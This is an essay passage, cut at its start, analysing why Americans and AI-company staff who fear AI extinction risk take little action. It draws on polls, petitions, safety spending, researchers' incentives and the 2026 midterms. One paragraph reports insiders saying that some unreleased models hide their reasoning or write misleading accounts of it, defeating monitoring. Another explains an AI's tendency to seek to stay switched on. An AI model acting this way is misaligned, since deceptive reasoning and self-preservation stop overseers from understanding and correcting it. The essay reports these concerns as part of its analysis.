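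Free riding can't explain this, because naming an issue to a pollster takes almost no effort. Some voters may have thought that extinction was likely but centuries away, since the question gave no date. Others may have had to leave AI out to make room for rent and healthcare. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see it affecting their own lives. Flood insurance sells best after a flood for much the same reason. One result from the same poll supports Jain's argument. In most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, but they didn't oppose one in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI has already spread furthest.

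### What people do

Signing a petition takes little more effort than stating an opinion. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. More than 100,000 people around the world signed within a few months. The United States has about 174 million registered voters, and 27% of them is about 47 million people. Even if the first 100,000 signatures had all come from that group, only about one in 470 of its members would have signed.

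If signing takes Ruth a minute, and she values her time at $30 an hour, it costs her 50 cents. A strict egoist would sign only if one more name lowered the risk by at least one in 20 million, which is very unlikely. But a partial altruist who thought her signature lowered the risk by one in a trillion, as a dollar does in the optimistic example, should sign if she cares about every other American at least 1/6,800 as much as she cares about herself. Most of the 47 million had probably never heard of the statement, so the number of signatures depends on publicity as well as willingness to sign.

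Protests take more time, and they have been small. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story about the September survey, illustrated the public mood with a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall. One photograph is poor evidence about a whole movement, but no AI protest has come near the size of the climate strikes of September 2019, which drew at least six million people worldwide by the organisers' count. One marcher makes as little difference to the climate as to AI, so the difference in turnout, like the one between voting and emailing a politician, must have some other cause, such as people having friends who were going.

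Many people who fear AI also use it. In the October 2025 survey that SmarterArticles cites, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People who fear AI but use it are making the same choice that AI Impacts described in its example of the $100 AI lawyer. Cancelling a $20 subscription would take $20 a month from a very large industry, and the user would lose a tool that saves them time every day.

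### Whether information changes beliefs

Some of those who do nothing may not have heard the arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested what happens when people hear them. In March 2026, Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, which took about an hour, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

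About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest didn't change it.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
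| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The effect was largest among newcomers, as one would expect if they were learning. The fall among experts came from only two people changing their minds. The share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%.

People who attend an evening talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are not typical, and this audience's average estimate before the talk was three times that of AI researchers in a 2023 survey (16.2%). No comparison group heard a different talk. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers out of politeness or because of the mood in the room. Nobody checked whether the change lasted until the following week.

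The survey also didn't measure action. An organiser could have given everyone $10 on the way out and let them keep it or donate it, or counted how many wrote to a politician within a month. Without a measure like that, the study shows only that an hour of argument can change opinions, which may be easier to change than behaviour. Suppose Ruth had gone, and her estimate of the risk had risen from 5% to 50%. If safety spending removes a fixed proportion of the risk, a dollar from her would now buy her ten times as much safety, but that safety would still be worth only a hundredth of a cent to her. The value to her of the $3 tax would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, but she already had an overwhelming reason to vote for it.

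### Money for safety and money for AI

There is no official total for spending on AI safety, and funders' announcements cover different things. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months for technical research on making AI safe. The British government's first £100 million, announced in 2023, went to a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests models for many dangers, including help with cyberattacks. The US Congress gave the equivalent American institute up to $10 million in 2024. Together these come to about $175 million, excluding other donors, other governments and these funders' later spending.

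It also leaves out spending by AI companies, which may well be the largest share. Companies rarely publish a figure, and one would be hard to interpret, because some work, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, makes a product both safer and easier to sell. Their promises are a poor guide to what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team within a year.

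Lashkari's estimate of US investment in AI, about 1% of GDP, comes to more than $310 billion a year, over 1,700 times the $175 million counted for safety. The true ratio must be smaller, since the safety figure leaves out so much. But even $3 billion a year for safety would be only about a hundredth of the investment in AI, and far below the amount that would be optimal for a selfish society in Jones's model.

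Investors can hope to profit from AI because companies can charge each customer who uses their models. Safety is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so we would expect low spending on it even if investors took the risk seriously.

### The employee's choice

Ruth can do almost nothing to change the risk, but the people who build AI can do more. Consider a researcher who works on making models more capable, and suppose that a year of this work raises the risk of extinction by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The figure is invented, but it isn't absurd: 10,000 people who each added that much would together add ten percentage points. If the researcher's life is worth $10 million, the work costs the researcher

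0.001% × $10 million = $100

of their own survival. If the job pays $200,000 a year more than the next best one, a strict egoist will take it without hesitation. They should refuse only if their own work raised the risk by more than two percentage points a year.

An egoist would therefore lose more than they gained by resigning, even if they were very frightened of AI. According to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was better than one in ten. At the same rate, a 10% risk of death is as bad for a person as losing $1 million. But if the researcher resigned, the risk would fall only by the amount their own work had been adding, so staying in the job doesn't prove that they disbelieve their own estimate.

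For anyone who cares about other people, the sum looks very different.

| Who decides | Change in the risk | Cost in their own survival | Expected American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | 3,400 |
| The head of a large team | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | 34,000 |
| The head of a company | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | 3.4 million |

If each life is valued at $10 million, 3,400 deaths are a loss of $34 billion. The researcher would give up $200,000 to prevent that loss if they cared about every other American just 1/170,000 as much as about themselves. Another researcher might take the job and do nearly as much harm. If resigning prevented only 1% of the loss, the researcher would need to care 1/1,700 as much about others, which is still far less concern than Andreoni and Miller's students showed for a stranger. Salary alone can't explain why a partial altruist who accepted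 these numbers would stay.

Company heads can change the risk much more, but they also have more to lose by stopping. AI Impacts imagines someone deciding whether to call off the largest model yet, given what they think is a 1% chance that it will be the one that threatens humanity. They go ahead because they value humanity's future highly, but not ten times as much as their career. A billionaire who would pay $50 billion to escape certain death should pay $500 million to escape a 1% risk. A leader whose shares would gain several billion dollars from a successful launch could therefore still go ahead out of pure self-interest. AI Impacts adds that the harm may take decades to arrive, while the benefits of deploying a model are immediate.

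### Other reasons to stay

Some staff at AI companies think that their presence makes AI safer. A safety researcher who lowers the risk by 0.001% saves 3,400 American lives in expectation and earns a good salary for it. An outsider may find it hard to tell this researcher from a colleague who is there for the money. Political donations are better evidence of motive, because a strict egoist would keep the money. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that fought over AI in the 2026 US elections, lists Anthropic researchers among the donors to political committees that want binding rules for AI companies. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also helped to fund another such committee, Dream NYC.

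This motive should also weaken when people stop trusting their employer. Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. SmarterArticles reports that he resigned in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. We can't tell from one resignation how often this happens.

Competition gives leaders a different reason to continue. If a rival would build the same model six months later, stopping achieves little, and if the rival is more careless, stopping may increase the risk. Someone who sincerely thinks this way should welcome a rule that slows everyone down, and several leaders say they do. Ortutay and Sanders report that heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. *US Midterms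 Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among people concerned about the risk over whether to persuade developers to stop or try to keep the most responsible ones ahead.

Calling for limits takes little effort, however, and some large donations have gone to critics of regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the network Leading the Future, according to Gage. The network argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should replace the states' own rules. A donor could believe all of that and still want a worldwide limit, but the gift makes it harder to believe that competition is the only thing keeping the industry from acting on its concerns.

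Leaders and staff may also want the benefits AI could bring, and the public shares some of that hope. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI. But on Bostrom's assumptions, the chance of a much longer life gives an 80-year-old investor a selfish reason to want AI developed quickly, while it gives young staff a reason to wait.

The simplest explanation for inaction is that people doubt the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and asked whether they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI were generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people working in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Many were unfamiliar with the main arguments. About 63% knew "instrumental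 convergence" only by name or not at all. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

The industry answers came from only about 18 people, and nine in ten of those whom Field contacted didn't reply. People in the industry may play down the danger because their salaries depend on AI, or people who fear AI may avoid jobs that involve building it. The industry group still tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In a wider YouGov survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology worried that some technology would end the human race, almost the same as the 41% of all Americans.

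Some people inside the leading AI companies do believe the risk is serious. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer think the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some of the models hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it, which defeats one of the main ways of monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees told Mills that their executives no longer understood how severe the risks are, and researchers feared that profit would take priority over safety.

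These people believe in the danger, and at least some of them still work there. Talking to a reporter anonymously carries some risk, but far less than resigning. That choice fits someone who cares about the outcome but won't give up a career for it. It fits equally well with someone who stays to win the argument from inside, which might work. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own detriment, that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's critics would agree with that last point, because people inside a company can lose control of a model that the public never sees.

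### The midterm elections, a lawsuit and large gifts

Ruth's inaction is common but not universal. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections) spent $72.3 million on races because of AI. Gage attributes $27.9 million to the industry's side, led by Leading the Future, and $44.4 million to groups that favour regulation. Earlier that autumn, Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had reported no new donations for a whole quarter.

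If everybody were a strict egoist, we would expect the industry's side to have spent far more than the safety side. Its main donors own large stakes in AI companies, so they could profit directly from lighter regulation, while a safety donor benefits from a safer world no more than anyone else does. Olson would have predicted an easy victory for the investors. But the comparison overstates the safety side's strength, because Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, and some of the groups that favoured regulation had little concern about extinction. Gage calls these groups populists and says they object to who controls AI rather than to the technology itself.

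The largest gift on the safety side also came from the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit whose network of committees backed candidates from both parties. The gift may be sincere, and it may also help Anthropic commercially, because a company that already spends heavily on precautions loses less than its rivals from a law that requires them.

Candidates who favoured regulation did well, but so did Democrats in general, who gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. Two populist groups opposed ten candidates, nearly all Republicans, and all ten lost. The Democrats whom Public First backed won, while the Republicans it backed mostly lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most Republicans backed by AI committees lost. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result better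 than who paid for the advertisements.

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is far more than the 6% who had named AI in June, but voters in the exit poll could call any number of things a major factor, and Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more of them mentioned corruption and the cost of living. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

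On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as the trade publication Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger. Strict egoists would not have brought the case, because a few organisations are paying for it while everyone would benefit if it made AI safer.

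### Whether politics fits the theory better than donation

Political spending can do more good per dollar than other spending. Suppose the $44.4 million raised the chance of a good AI law by ten percentage points, and the law would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each dollar would then do more than $7,000 worth of good for Americans, about twice as much as in the optimistic example. But the reduction in a donor's own risk from each dollar would be worth only two thousandths of a cent to an ordinary donor, and 11 cents to the billionaire who would pay $50 billion to live. A strict egoist would therefore refuse to fund a campaign for the same reason they refuse to fund research.

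In a poll, 86% of Americans said that companies should meet safety standards, an answer that required no sacrifice. Far fewer signed the petition, and fewer still seem to have marched. The pattern fits Caplan's prediction that people are more public-spirited when it requires little sacrifice.

Voting for a candidate involves more sacrifice than it seems to, because the candidate also has positions on everything else. If Ruth prefers one candidate on AI and the other on taxes and abortion, voting based on AI means giving up her say on the other two issues. A ballot measure avoids this problem because it covers only one issue. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and according to Gage, 40 of them went against the industry.

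The theory predicts that result, since people already at the polling station could oppose a data centre with no extra effort. But the result is weaker evidence about how people respond to the risk of extinction. A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills, and one vote matters a little in a small local electorate, so ordinary self-interest may explain most of the opposition. Nobody has yet put a safety tax on a ballot. The case for the theory would be much stronger if most of the 86% voted for one and then didn't donate to the same cause.

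How easy an action is can't fully explain whether people take it. The quarter of voters who expected extinction could have named AI as one of their two issues with no extra effort, but they named other issues. Politicians who read the same polls had little reason to think they would lose votes by ignoring the subject. The election may change that. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass strong safety standards early in 2027, including mandatory testing for the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign them. Such a law would make the companies pay for precautions. They would pass some of the cost on to customers such as Ruth, who would then pay for AI safety through her subscriptions without having decided to.
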